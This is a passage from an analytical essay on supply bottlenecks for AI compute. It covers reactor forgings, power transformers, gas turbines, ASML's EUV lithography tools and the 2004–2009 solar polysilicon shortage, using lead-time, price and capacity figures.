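A new power plant needs a turbine to generate electricity and a transformer to send it to the grid. Few companies make this equipment, and they build it to order. Each site has its own voltages and its own limits on space and weight, so engineers often have to design a unit for its buyer, and factories can't build up stock when orders are low.

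Every unit also has to pass through a few very large machines or rooms, such as the press that squeezes a hot ingot into shape or the bay where engineers test a finished transformer at high voltage. If a factory has one test bay and each transformer occupies it for a week, the factory can ship about 50 a year, however many workers it hires. A second bay needs a tall building, heavy cranes and its own test equipment, all of which last for decades. Like the American toolmakers, owners worry about paying for them through the next slump.

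### Reactor forgings in the 2000s

In the mid-2000s, utilities in several countries were planning reactors again, and many people in the industry expected one steel plant in Japan to limit construction. A reactor's core sits inside a thick steel pressure vessel. Reactor makers prefer to forge the largest sections of the vessel in one piece, because inspectors have to check every weld for as long as the plant runs. For the biggest new designs, this takes a press of 14,000 to 15,000 tons and hot ingots of 500 to 600 tons, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*.

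Japan Steel Works had such a press at Muroran and claimed about 80% of the world market for large nuclear forgings. The Japan Times' *Maker of largest ingots has market lock* (2008) reported that the company could make only enough of its largest forgings for four reactor vessels a year. Utilities were making $100 million down payments on parts they would not need for years. Electricity Forum's *Nuclear revival bumps against atrophy* reported a wait of two to three years and quoted testimony to the US Congress describing ultra-heavy forgings as "the most significant chokepoint".

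World Nuclear News' *Japan Steel Works prepares for orders* reported that the United States might build 31 new reactors and China 25. At four sets of forgings a year, the Muroran plant would have needed 14 years to supply forgings for all 56.

Japan Steel Works then tripled its capacity, to about twelve sets a year, by early 2011. It spent ¥80 billion (about $840 million) on a new forging shop, a second 14,000-ton press and other equipment. At the new rate, 56 reactors would have taken less than five years.

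Rivals expanded too. Doosan, in South Korea, started up a 17,000-ton press in 2010, and Chinese plants more than doubled their 2007 capacity, to about ten sets a year. Atomic Insights' *Reactor Vessel Forging Constraint Rapidly Disappearing* pointed to expansion plans at other forges, including Sheffield Forgemasters in England. Sheffield shelved its big press after the British government withdrew an £80 million loan in 2010, but by then the other forges had added plenty of capacity.

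In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant, and several countries dropped or delayed their reactor plans. Japan Steel Works then expected orders to fill only 70% of its enlarged capacity. World Nuclear News' *JSW optimistic over order book* reported that the company hoped for six or seven large products a year from overseas in the longer term. According to The Shashi's *Expanding steelmaking and forging capacity at Muroran, tilting to large nuclear forgings*, a company history, it took a ¥35 billion write-down in the year to March 2016. That was more than two-fifths of what the expansion had cost. The same history says demand returned to the plant only fifteen years later.

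Forgings probably never limited how many reactors the world built. American regulators issued the first of the new reactor licenses in February 2012, so a utility that joined a three-year queue for forgings in 2008 would have received them before it was allowed to use them. The regulators eventually licensed 14 large reactors under the new process, and utilities started building only four. The forges had room for the other ten, but nobody placed the orders. Cheap natural gas and the expected cost of the reactors explain this much better than a shortage of forgings.

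Doosan won the contracts for the vessels of the four reactors that went ahead, so even the American buyers depended less on Muroran than people had feared. As of 2009, Westinghouse, which designed those reactors, could still get the vessel lid and three complicated steam-generator parts only from Japan Steel Works. But the worst delays came from design changes and late deliveries of prefabricated sections from a factory in Louisiana.

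Forgings might have become a limit if nobody had expanded capacity. If the 70% applied to vessel sets, it came to about eight a year, twice what the plant could make in 2007. The warnings of 2008 were therefore reasonable, and they proved wrong partly because several companies responded by building presses. The waiting list was weaker evidence of a shortage, because American companies had ordered forgings before any customer had committed to buying a reactor.

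### Building a large power transformer

A transformer has two sets of coils around a steel core. Alternating current in one set magnetizes the core, and the changing magnetic field produces a voltage in the other. The voltages are in the same ratio as the numbers of turns in the coils, so with 1,000 turns on one side and 100 on the other, 345,000 volts becomes 34,500.

A transformer's core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, an alloy of iron and silicon. Mills roll and heat it so that its crystals line up, which makes the steel easy to magnetize in one direction. Workers cut and stack thousands of sheets, each about a quarter of a millimeter thick, because a solid block would waste power and overheat. Few mills make this steel, and the United States has only one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs.

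Workers then wind the coils, guiding paper-wrapped copper by hand onto a turning form and adding spacers. One large coil can take weeks. A mistake may not show until the transformer fails years later, so factories don't give this job to new recruits.

A transformer's paper insulation absorbs water from the air and can break down at high voltage when damp. The factory therefore bakes the assembled core and coils under vacuum for days, then seals them in a steel tank and fills it with oil.

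Next, engineers apply voltages well above normal, including sharp pulses that imitate lightning, and measure how much power the transformer wastes and how hot it gets. If it fails, a crew has to drain the oil, lift out the coils, find and repair the fault, then dry and test the unit again. This can take months and disrupt the schedule for every transformer behind it.

Even without its oil, a finished large transformer is too heavy for an ordinary truck. It usually travels by ship, barge or a special railcar with many axles. Road haulers need permits and must check that each bridge can bear the load. At the site, another crew attaches the fittings, refills it with oil and repeats some of the tests.

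### Transformer lead times and prices

Most published figures on American transformers come from the research firm Wood Mackenzie. They aren't strictly comparable from year to year, because those for 2021 and 2024 are averages across transformer types, but the pattern is clear.

| Date | Power transformers | Smaller distribution transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 50 weeks | |
| 2023 | over 100 weeks | over 100 weeks at the peak |
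| 2024 | about 120 weeks | |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks | about 30 weeks |
| May 2026 | up to four years for the largest | |

The latest figure, which pv magazine (2026) attributes to analysts at the accounting firm PwC, is a maximum rather than an average, so it is not evidence of a sharp deterioration. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* already gave a range of 80 to 210 weeks (about four years) for large units in 2024. Lead times for large transformers therefore rose quickly until about 2024 and have probably changed little since.

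By contrast, the average lead time for distribution transformers, which supply streets and small buildings, fell by more than two-thirds in two years, according to EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. Utilities had stockpiled one common type in 2022 and 2023, which reduced later orders. Makers of small units can also expand without giant cranes and test bays.

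POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reports that prices also rose between 2019 and 2025, by 77% for power transformers and 45% for generator step-up units, the large transformers that connect power plants to the grid. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter in the same period, so the real increases were roughly 40% and 15%. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled. Expensive copper and steel can't explain higher margins, so this is good evidence of a real shortage.

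Step-up transformers rose less in price than other power transformers, even though demand for them rose more, by 274% compared with 116% for substation units. Their average lead time in mid-2025 was longer, at 144 weeks. Makers were evidently rationing them more by waiting time than by price.

Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers in 2025 would fall 30% short of American demand, which had risen 119% since 2019. If supply matched demand in 2019, it had grown by about half in six years, so it could expand, but not as fast as demand. E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* reports that 80% of large high-voltage units are imported.

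Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American transformer factories since 2023. Siemens Energy is building its first American plant for large power transformers in Charlotte, North Carolina, and expects to start production in early 2027. Eaton aims to start production in 2027 at a South Carolina plant that will make smaller units. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a factory in South Boston, Virginia, which should be the country's largest for big units by 2028. The company also plans to nearly triple output at a plant in Quebec. These factories could start to shorten the queue in 2028 if the manufacturers can train enough winders.

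Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers from many makers, disputes that there is a shortage. He told POWER magazine that he could deliver a standard substation unit of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings. He blamed utilities' purchasing rules, which keep unfamiliar makers off their lists of approved suppliers. Tarver typically earns 12% to 15% on each sale, and his timetable leaves out the months before the drawings are ready. Still, he and Wood Mackenzie could both be right if the well-known makers have full order books while others have spare capacity.

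Utilities have reason to be strict, because they could wait years to replace a failed transformer. A data-center owner in a hurry may be more willing to risk using a new supplier. If Tarver is right, the shortage should be milder for AI companies than for the average buyer.

Projects delayed only by a missing transformer are harder to find. Liu and Wang's *Fortune Electric invests NT$2.5 billion to expand transformer production* links reported delays at American data centers to aging grids and supply problems. In late 2025, two finished data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty while they waited for power. The city's utility was upgrading lines and substations, so transformers were at most part of the problem. A site also can't open without switchgear, which controls and cuts off current and had an average lead time of 44 weeks in mid-2025.

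### Gas turbines

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova's commitments have more than doubled since mid-2025. They include firm orders and "slot reservations", in which a customer pays to hold a production date and signs the full order later.

| Date | GE Vernova's orders and reservations |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 GW |
| September 2025 | 62 GW |
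| December 2025 | 83 GW |
| March 2026 | 100 GW |
| June 2026 | 116 GW |
| December 2026 (forecast) | at least 130 GW |

The 2025 figures up to September come from GE Vernova (2025), and Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows* gives the next two. Jaffe (2026) reported backlogs of 69 gigawatts at Siemens Energy and 35 gigawatts at Mitsubishi in August. Together the three companies had about 220 gigawatts of turbines to build for all kinds of customers worldwide.

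In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts of gas turbines and signed deals for 20 gigawatts. At 3 gigawatts a quarter, it would need almost ten years to clear its 116-gigawatt backlog. But it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. To deliver the whole backlog by the end of 2031, it would have to ship about 21 gigawatts a year, nearly twice its second-quarter rate.

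GE Vernova plans to do roughly this. It had set a target of 20 gigawatts a year from the second half of 2026 and 24 by 2028, and Utility Dive reported in October 2025 that the company had added hundreds of factory workers and machines. One quarter's shipments are only a rough guide, since a few large turbines can easily slip into the next quarter. Even so, the delivery dates GE Vernova is quoting depend on output it had not yet reached.

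The blades nearest the flame are among the slowest parts of a gas turbine to make. They work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Foundries cast them from nickel alloys around ceramic cores, which leave channels for cooling air, and often grow each blade as a single crystal. Few foundries can do this reliably, and those few also supply jet engine makers. The biggest shafts are also difficult to make, because they require large forges. Muroran makes turbine and generator shafts as well as reactor parts.

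Turbine makers have expanded carefully, partly because American orders collapsed after 2001 and left their factories short of work for years. Siemens Energy's total backlog, which includes grid equipment and wind turbines, reached €164 billion in 2026, nearly four times its yearly revenue. Its workforce grew by about 5% that year. Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden* reports that Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, expected to hire more people in the coming year but thought it too early to say whether hiring would continue to 2030. He wanted to avoid a later restructuring.

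Orders may already be slowing. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors on October 28, 2026, that turbine orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). The company's forecast implies it will add at least 14 gigawatts in the second half of the year, compared with 33 in the first. But it had just raised that forecast from 125 gigawatts to at least 130.

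Customers may need fewer turbines than they thought, in which case prices should fall and earlier delivery dates should open up as customers give up their reservations. Or they may have little use for a turbine that arrives in 2031, and should turn to smaller machines that they can get sooner. GE Vernova's second-quarter orders offer some support for the latter explanation, since they included 61 aeroderivative turbines, which are smaller units based on jet engines, and 52 heavy-duty ones (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026).

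### Nested shortages

A shortage is harder to relieve when the factories that would relieve it need equipment that is also scarce. In March 2026 the Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes warned that this was happening with memory chips. Liu reported in *Micron's Singapore expansion could trigger global transformer shortage* that a new plant for the American memory maker Micron would need hundreds of transformers, and that the strain on supply could affect AI data centers.

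Tom's Hardware's *Micron's $24 billion Singapore fab could need 500 transformers* relayed that the plant would need 400 to 500 transformers, compared with 100 to 150 for a standard fab, and that no Taiwanese maker could fill the order in a year. It also said that two of these makers, Fortune Electric and Allis Electric, had raised prices by 20% to 30%, and that some makers had refused to quote for large chip projects. The headline says the order is more than double the output of any manufacturer, but the text supports only the comparison with individual Taiwanese makers.

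Most of these transformers must be fairly small, because five hundred units of 100 megawatts each could carry 50 gigawatts, about six times Singapore's peak demand. Micron's order therefore competes mainly for small and medium-sized transformers, and only a few of the units are likely to need the biggest test bays.

The timing could still be tight. Micron broke ground in January 2026 and aims to begin production in late 2028. If it ordered a large transformer that month and waited the American average of 128 weeks, it would receive the transformer in July 2028. Crews need power to install and test the chipmaking equipment months before production starts. Micron may have avoided the problem by ordering its transformers before it broke ground.

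The Singapore plant also won't affect accelerators directly because of the kind of memory it will make. It belongs to a complex that makes NAND flash, the memory used for storage, according to Asia Electronics Industry's *Micron to Boost Chip Supply Grit in New Singapore Line*. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which uses a different type of chip. The companies that make high-bandwidth memory are also building fabs that need transformers, so the DigiTimes warning is plausible, but it predicted delays to fabs and did not document one.

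If transformers did hold up memory fabs, transformer makers would face a choice like the one toolmakers faced with a new lathe. A transformer sent to a data center can power accelerators as soon as the site opens, while one sent to a memory fab allows more accelerators to be made a few years later. Each maker sells to whoever ordered first or pays most, and nobody weighs one use against the other.

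Transformers depend on scarce parts as well. A high-voltage transformer can't operate without bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current through the wall of its tank. In October 2026 GE Vernova agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench, which makes bushings and related equipment. Trench had about $5 billion of backlog and framework agreements, some extending into the next decade, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance*.

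Buying a supplier gives the new owner more say over who gets the output, but it does not add capacity. The French reactor builder Areva did something similar during the forgings scare, when it took a 1.3% stake in Japan Steel Works and secured supplies until at least 2016. World Nuclear News' *Reactor parts deal for Areva* called the supply agreement a significant move to meet demand. Areva's rivals could not be sure that Japan Steel Works' Muroran plant would still have capacity for their orders. GE Vernova doesn't expect to complete its purchase until late 2027, so the deal will do little for transformer supply before then.

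### Substitutes

The simplest way to get more transformers out of an existing factory is to order the same design repeatedly. If buyers agreed on a few standard designs, engineers could reuse their drawings, workers would wind coils faster, and factories could build some units before receiving orders. A company with ten similar data centers can standardize more easily than a utility whose old substations all differ. Standard designs would still need the same steel and time in the test bay.

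A buyer can also replace one very large transformer with two or three smaller ones, which more factories can make, but the site then needs more space, more switchgear and more steel in total. Using smaller transformers works best where the utility can deliver the power at a lower voltage.

Refurbished transformers can arrive sooner than new ones, especially if a retired power plant has one with the right voltages. Rewinding an old unit reuses the core and tank, but it requires copper, skilled winders, a drying oven and a test bay, all of which are scarce. A buyer also needs a particular voltage, size and condition, so most used transformers may be of little help, as was the case with most of the machine tools that American officials inspected in Japan during the Korean War.

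Gas turbines have better substitutes. Reciprocating engines, which work like very large truck engines, produce roughly 2 to 20 megawatts each. A 300-megawatt site would need at least 15 of the largest, but one or two spares would be enough to keep it running. ProEnergy, a company in Missouri, builds 48-megawatt generators around used jet-engine cores. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, and their small, repeated modules suit factory production much better than one-off machines do. Some American data centers run on diesel generators, though neighbors object to the noise and fumes.

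Most of these substitutes cost more to run than a large turbine, but an AI company can afford that. Suppose a 100-megawatt data center contains $3 billion worth of accelerators that lose a fifth of their value each year, so leaving them idle costs $50 million a month. If a substitute adds $50 to the price of each megawatt-hour, running the site on it for a year adds about $44 million. The more expensive power is therefore worth paying for if it gets the data center running even one month sooner.

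The substitutes have to expand too. Bloom Energy, the leading American maker of fuel cells for data centers, planned in 2025 to double its capacity to 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026. That is a tenth of the yearly output GE Vernova was aiming for in turbines, but a year's output could power 20 data centers of 100 megawatts. On-site engines and fuel cells can also supply a data center at moderate voltages, so a site that runs on them without a grid connection may not need a large power transformer.

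## Lithography tools

Makers of advanced logic chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, and ASML is the only firm that makes them (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). A data center owner who cannot get a gas turbine can buy engines or fuel cells instead, but these chipmakers have no comparable alternative.

### How an EUV machine works

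A chipmaker coats a wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it, and projects a pattern onto it. Other machines then remove or add material to match the pattern. Patel, in *Dylan Patel*, a March 2026 interview with the head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a 3-nanometer wafer goes through this about 70 times, of which around 20 need EUV. (The "3 nanometers" is the name of a process generation, not a measurement.)

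Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools, which print many of the other layers. An EUV machine works as follows:

1. A generator fires about 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. Laser pulses flatten each droplet, then a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light.
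2. A curved mirror collects the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses.
3. The light reflects off the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer.
4. More mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer through a narrow slit. The mask and wafer sit on stages that move in opposite directions, so the slit sweeps across an area of 26 by 33 millimeters.
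5. The wafer stage moves to a fresh area and the machine scans again, a motion that SemiAnalysis calls "step-and-scan".

Each mirror is coated with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects at most about 70% of the light. Less than 3% is left after ten reflections, so the source has to be very powerful. Each pattern also has to land within about 3 nanometers of the one below it, although Patel says the stages accelerate at around nine times the force of gravity.

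ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes and rebuilds it there. Patel says this takes many months.

The mirrors are probably the hardest part to make in larger numbers. The German company Zeiss makes them through a subsidiary in which ASML holds a 24.9% stake, according to a reader's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. Patel thinks each machine needs about 18 mirrors and guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make them. To supply 65 machines a year, Zeiss would have to make about 1,200 nearly perfect mirrors annually.

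Zeiss has already held up ASML's older product line, its DUV machines. The most advanced of these are immersion tools, which have a film of water between the lens and the wafer. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion tools than customers turned out to want, so sales were weak in the first half of 2026, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July call with analysts. ASML expected to make up most of the lost sales by the end of the year, so the mistake caused a delay of months.

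### ASML's output and orders

The sales figures up to 2024 in the table below come from ASML's annual reports and include a few High-NA machines, a newer type with larger optics. The later figures cover only the standard type, called low-NA.

| Year | EUV tools |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 26 |
| 2020 | 31 |
| 2021 | 42 |
| 2022 | 40 |
| 2023 | 53 |
| 2024 | 44 |
| 2025 | 44 |
| 2026, expected | about 65 |
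| 2027, planned | about 85 |
| 2028, under study | about 110 |

Sales hardly grew between 2021 and 2025, then rose by almost half in one year. The tools sold from 2019 to 2025 total 280, which fits Patel's estimate that chipmakers already had 250 to 300.

In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it would add 30% to its EUV capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Patel had predicted in March that ASML would make 80 tools in 2027 and only a little over 100 a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. If ASML carries out both expansions, it will pass that level in 2028, two years earlier than Patel predicted.

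In October ASML said that even these increases would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. It can reach 110 tools by making better use of its existing cleanrooms (dust-free assembly halls), but going much further will be harder. ASML started building a major expansion in Eindhoven in September, but the first phase will not be finished until 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

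Lead times have grown. By July ASML had sold almost all its low-NA tools for 2027 and had many orders for 2028. A chipmaker that orders now should therefore expect to wait about two years, compared with the 12 to 18 months that Epoch AI estimated for chipmaking equipment in 2025.

### Comparison with wartime machine tools

Like American toolmakers in 1940, ASML makes the equipment other factories need to expand, and it has been wary of overbuilding. In October 2025 it promised only that its 2026 sales would not fall below those of 2025 (ASML, 2025). A year later it expected 2026 sales to rise by about 36%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

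But ASML plans to expand more slowly, raising annual EUV output by a factor of 2.5 between 2025 and 2028, while American machine-tool output grew by a factor of 7.7 between 1939 and 1942. Toolmakers could send work to other metalworking firms, and a customer could try hundreds of toolmakers, but no other company can assemble an EUV tool or make its mirrors. ASML does have the advantage of needing few of its own machines to expand, whereas toolmakers had to keep some of their output.

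ASML also knows more about future demand than any single toolmaker did, because it receives every EUV order. Customers cannot inflate the backlog by ordering the same tool from two suppliers, but together they can still order too many. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, Intel and Elon Musk's new Terafab all plan to expand, and several may be counting on the same AI customers.

During the war, the government took on much of the toolmakers' risk. Chipmakers now take on some of ASML's risk by ordering two years ahead, and some have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. But these inquiries aren't binding, and EUV tools last at least a decade, so a pause in chipmakers' expansion would hurt ASML badly.

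### How many tools one gigawatt needs

We can estimate how many EUV tools it takes to make one gigawatt of accelerators, meaning enough to use a gigawatt of data center capacity. The assumptions are deliberately simple:

1. Each accelerator uses 3 kilowatts, including its share of processors, networking and cooling. A gigawatt then runs about 333,000 accelerators.
2. Each has two logic chips close to the largest size an EUV tool can print in one scan, as Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators do. About 60 such chips fit on a wafer. If 36 of them work, the wafer supplies 18 accelerators, so a gigawatt takes about 18,500 logic wafers.
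3. Each also has eight memory stacks of twelve chips. At 300 usable chips per wafer, that takes about 107,000 memory wafers.
4. A logic wafer needs 20 EUV passes, as Patel estimates, and a memory wafer needs about five, which is what his totals imply. The gigawatt therefore takes about 900,000 passes, more than half of them for memory.
5. A tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time (also Patel's figures), which comes to about 590,000 passes a year.

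On these assumptions, it takes about 1.5 tools a full year to make a gigawatt of accelerators. Patel's answer is 3.5.

| For one gigawatt | Simple estimate | Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 18,500 | 61,000 |
| Memory wafers | 107,000 | 170,000 |
| EUV passes | 0.9 million | 2 million |
| Tools working for a year | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Most of the gap comes from logic. Patel's total is 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometers and 6,000 at 5 nanometers. The 3-nanometer wafers alone have room for 3.3 million of the largest chips, or about ten for each accelerator in the simple estimate. The processors and network chips that the simple estimate leaves out must account for part of the difference, but doubling its logic wafers to include them would raise the result only to about 2.1 tools. Patel may also be assuming that more chips fail or that each accelerator uses less power. He gives no breakdown, so 3.5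 looks more like a cautious upper figure than a central estimate.

The assumed speed matters just as much. ASML rates its current EUV model at 230 wafers an hour, three times the speed Patel uses. Ratings are based on a modest dose of light, but many chip layers need more, and chipmakers still run older, slower machines. Patel says he left out speed improvements for simplicity. If the average tool managed 150 wafers an hour, the gigawatt in his estimate would need only 1.7 tools.

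EUV tools are a small part of the cost of AI compute. Patel estimates that the 3.5 tools needed to make a gigawatt of accelerators in a year cost $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion. The tools can make another gigawatt of accelerators the next year. If EUV became the limiting input, chipmakers could profitably pay several times today's price for a tool.

ASML has started to charge more. Patel said in March that ASML had never raised prices by more than its tools had improved. By October it had negotiated new prices with its main customers, and these will take full effect from 2028. The increase is consistent with a growing shortage, but as the sole supplier ASML could raise prices without one.

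### More chips from the same tools

A brighter light source exposes each wafer faster. Patel expects source power to rise from about 500 watts to 1,000, but that would not double output, because moving and aligning wafers also takes time. At 75 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 48 seconds. If exposure takes 36 of those seconds, doubling the power cuts the total to 30 seconds and raises output by 60%.

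ASML's next model, due in early 2027, has a rated speed of 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one. ASML expects 30% more machines in 2027 to add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines did, because they will be faster on average. It also sells upgrades for machines that chipmakers already own. Making 280 machines 10% faster would add as much capacity as 28 new ones, without using more cleanroom space. Demand for upgrades is strong, and ASML's service and upgrade sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about €400 million above its forecast.

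Chipmakers can also divert EUV tools from phone and computer chips. Patel thinks few are left to divert, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix, but his own figures suggest that many are. He expects America to add about 20 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026, which at 3.5 tools per gigawatt would occupy 70 tools, a quarter of those installed. Even allowing for other countries, AI probably uses well under half of them. Some of the remaining tools belong to chipmakers with few AI customers, so diverting those would take longer.

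Another option is to design a process with fewer EUV layers. TSMC reportedly cut them from about 25 in its first 3-nanometer process to about 19 in its second, which made the circuits slightly less dense. At 19 passes per wafer, the same tools can print almost a third more wafers. Memory makers, however, are replacing several DUV exposures with a single EUV exposure because it costs less, which will increase demand for EUV tools.

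A High-NA machine can print in one pass lines so fine that a low-NA machine needs two or more passes. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel is using a High-NA machine for some layers of a laptop processor. But each scan covers half the usual area, so the largest accelerator chips would need two scans joined together or a new design. Samsung plans to start volume production with High-NA in 2028, and TSMC by 2030 or 2031, so High-NA won't increase AI compute much before then.

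### Making advanced chips without EUV

DUV tools can print finer patterns than their wavelength normally allows if the chipmaker splits one layer into several exposures. For example, the machine can print every other line in the first exposure and the lines between them in the next.

Three immersion exposures need not take much longer than one EUV exposure. ASML plans an immersion tool rated at 330 wafers an hour. Even at half that speed, three exposures would take 65 seconds per wafer, compared with 48 seconds for one EUV exposure at Patel's speed. But each extra exposure requires more coating, etching and cleaning, and creates another chance to misalign the pattern. If 40 extra steps each ruined 0.5% of the chips, 18% of them would be lost. ASML does not expect to meet demand for immersion tools in 2027 or 2028 either.

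The approach can work well. TSMC introduced its 7-nanometer process in 2018 without EUV and used it to make Nvidia's A100 accelerator. Patel accepts that chipmakers might return to 7 nanometers if compute became valuable enough, but he thinks the chips would be much worse than their raw calculating speed suggests, because AI models run across many chips and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. He notes that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators can run some models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper ones. But the two come from nearly the same process generation, so most of that gain comes from better design, and engineers could apply some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometer chip.

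China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has to make 7-nanometer chips with ASML's DUV tools because export controls keep EUV tools out of the country. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 5- and 7-nanometer production. In early 2025 it reported that about 40% of the newest AI chips SMIC made for Huawei worked, up from 20% a year earlier. SMIC's yields have probably improved since.

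Output has been low too. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Together, those chips would need less than half a gigawatt of power.

The lack of EUV only partly explains SMIC's results. TSMC had good yields at 7 nanometers without it, so some of SMIC's losses must come from inexperience and restrictions on other equipment. Chinese firms were also short of advanced memory. A company like TSMC would probably lose much less by going back to DUV at 7 nanometers. At 5 nanometers and below, it would have to split more layers into more exposures, and no chipmaker has shown that it can do this cheaply in large volumes.

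Patel expects China to make its own DUV tools by 2030, perhaps around 100 a year, though he says that number is a wild guess. He thinks China will have working EUV tools by then but will not be able to make many. ASML took five to seven years to go from working EUV tools to mass production.

### When EUV could become the limiting input

The table below compares the number of EUV tools available for AI with the number AI would need. It assumes that accelerators and their memory can use half the tools installed at the start of each year, and that ASML sells 110 a year after 2028. New AI capacity starts at 20 gigawatts in 2026, which is Patel's figure for America alone.

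| Year | Half of installed tools | AI doubles yearly, 3.5 tools per gigawatt | AI doubles yearly, 1.5 tools per gigawatt | AI grows 50% a year, 3.5 tools per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 140 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| 2027 | 173 | 140 | 60 | 105 |
| 2028 | 215 | 280 | 120 | 158 |
| 2029 | 270 | 560 | 240 | 236 |
| 2030 | 325 | 1,120 | 480 | 354 |

If AI compute doubles every year and Patel's figure of 3.5 EUV tools per gigawatt is right, EUV tools become the limit in 2028, roughly when he predicts. At 1.5 tools per gigawatt, or with slower growth, this happens in 2030. If the tools got 10% faster each year, the limit in the slower-growth case would come after 2030, but there would still be a shortage in 2028 in the first case. Counting the rest of the world would make all these dates earlier.

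EUV tools need fab space. Suppose half of ASML's planned 85 tools for 2027 go to logic. At 20 passes per wafer, they could print about 105,000 more 3-nanometer wafers a month, roughly the capacity of one of TSMC's largest sites. In the interview, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel suggested a rough figure of 150,000 a month for all current 3-nanometer production. Chipmakers would therefore have to expand their cleanrooms very quickly to use the new tools, and Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build.

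Wafers were already scarce in 2026. According to Patel, TSMC told Google that it was sold out for the year and could add perhaps 5% to 10%. Since it was sold out, TSMC would have wanted any EUV tool it could use, yet in July ASML still described 85 tools for 2027 as a balance between what customers wanted and what it could supply. This suggests that a lack of factory space was limiting chipmakers more than a lack of EUV tools. By October they wanted more tools than ASML could deliver, probably because they had brought forward their plans for new fabs.

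Factory space will therefore probably limit the supply of advanced wafers through 2027. EUV tools could become the limit as new fabs open in 2028, and ASML will have little room to increase production before its Eindhoven expansion opens in 2029.

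## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

Memory makers are short of factory space too. They are expanding, but price collapses have bankrupted several of them, and the survivors worry about building too much. The companies that purify silicon for solar panels faced a similar choice twenty years ago.

### Silicon for solar panels, 2004–2009

Solar cells start as polysilicon, which chemical plants purify until it is at least 99.9999% silicon. Until the early 2000s the chip industry bought most of it, and solar companies relied largely on rejects and leftovers. Demand jumped after Germany improved its solar subsidies in 2004. The handful of companies that made nearly all the world's polysilicon could not keep up, because a new plant took two to three years to build.

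The price of silicon rose from about $30 a kilogram in 2004 to more than $400 in 2008 for buyers without a contract. By then a panel needed roughly 9 grams of silicon per watt, so at $400 a kilogram the silicon alone cost $3.60 per watt, while finished panels sold for about $4. Hardly any panel maker could have paid more, but most had long-term contracts and paid far less.

Industry counts of solar cell output differ, but they agree roughly on this pattern:

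| Year | Solar cells made worldwide | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.2 GW | |
| 2005 | 1.8 GW | 50% |
| 2006 | 2.5 GW | 39% |
| 2007 | 3.8 GW | 52% |
| 2008 | 7 GW | 84% |
| 2009 | 11 GW | 57% |

The shortage slowed growth in 2006 but never stopped it. Growth then jumped in 2008, when companies began to open the plants they had started building at the beginning of the shortage. Spain's generous subsidies also raised demand that year, but panel makers could not have met it without silicon from the new plants.

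Meanwhile, cell makers learned to use less silicon. They cut their wafers from about 300 micrometers thick to under 200, but this saved less than a third of the silicon because each saw cut also turned a layer almost as thick as the wafer into dust. More efficient cells saved some more.

Other companies avoided polysilicon by coating glass with a thin film of another material. First Solar, which used cadmium telluride, increased its annual output from about 20 megawatts in 2005 to more than 1,000 in 2009, when it was the world's largest panel maker. Over those years, thin film's market share roughly tripled to about a sixth.

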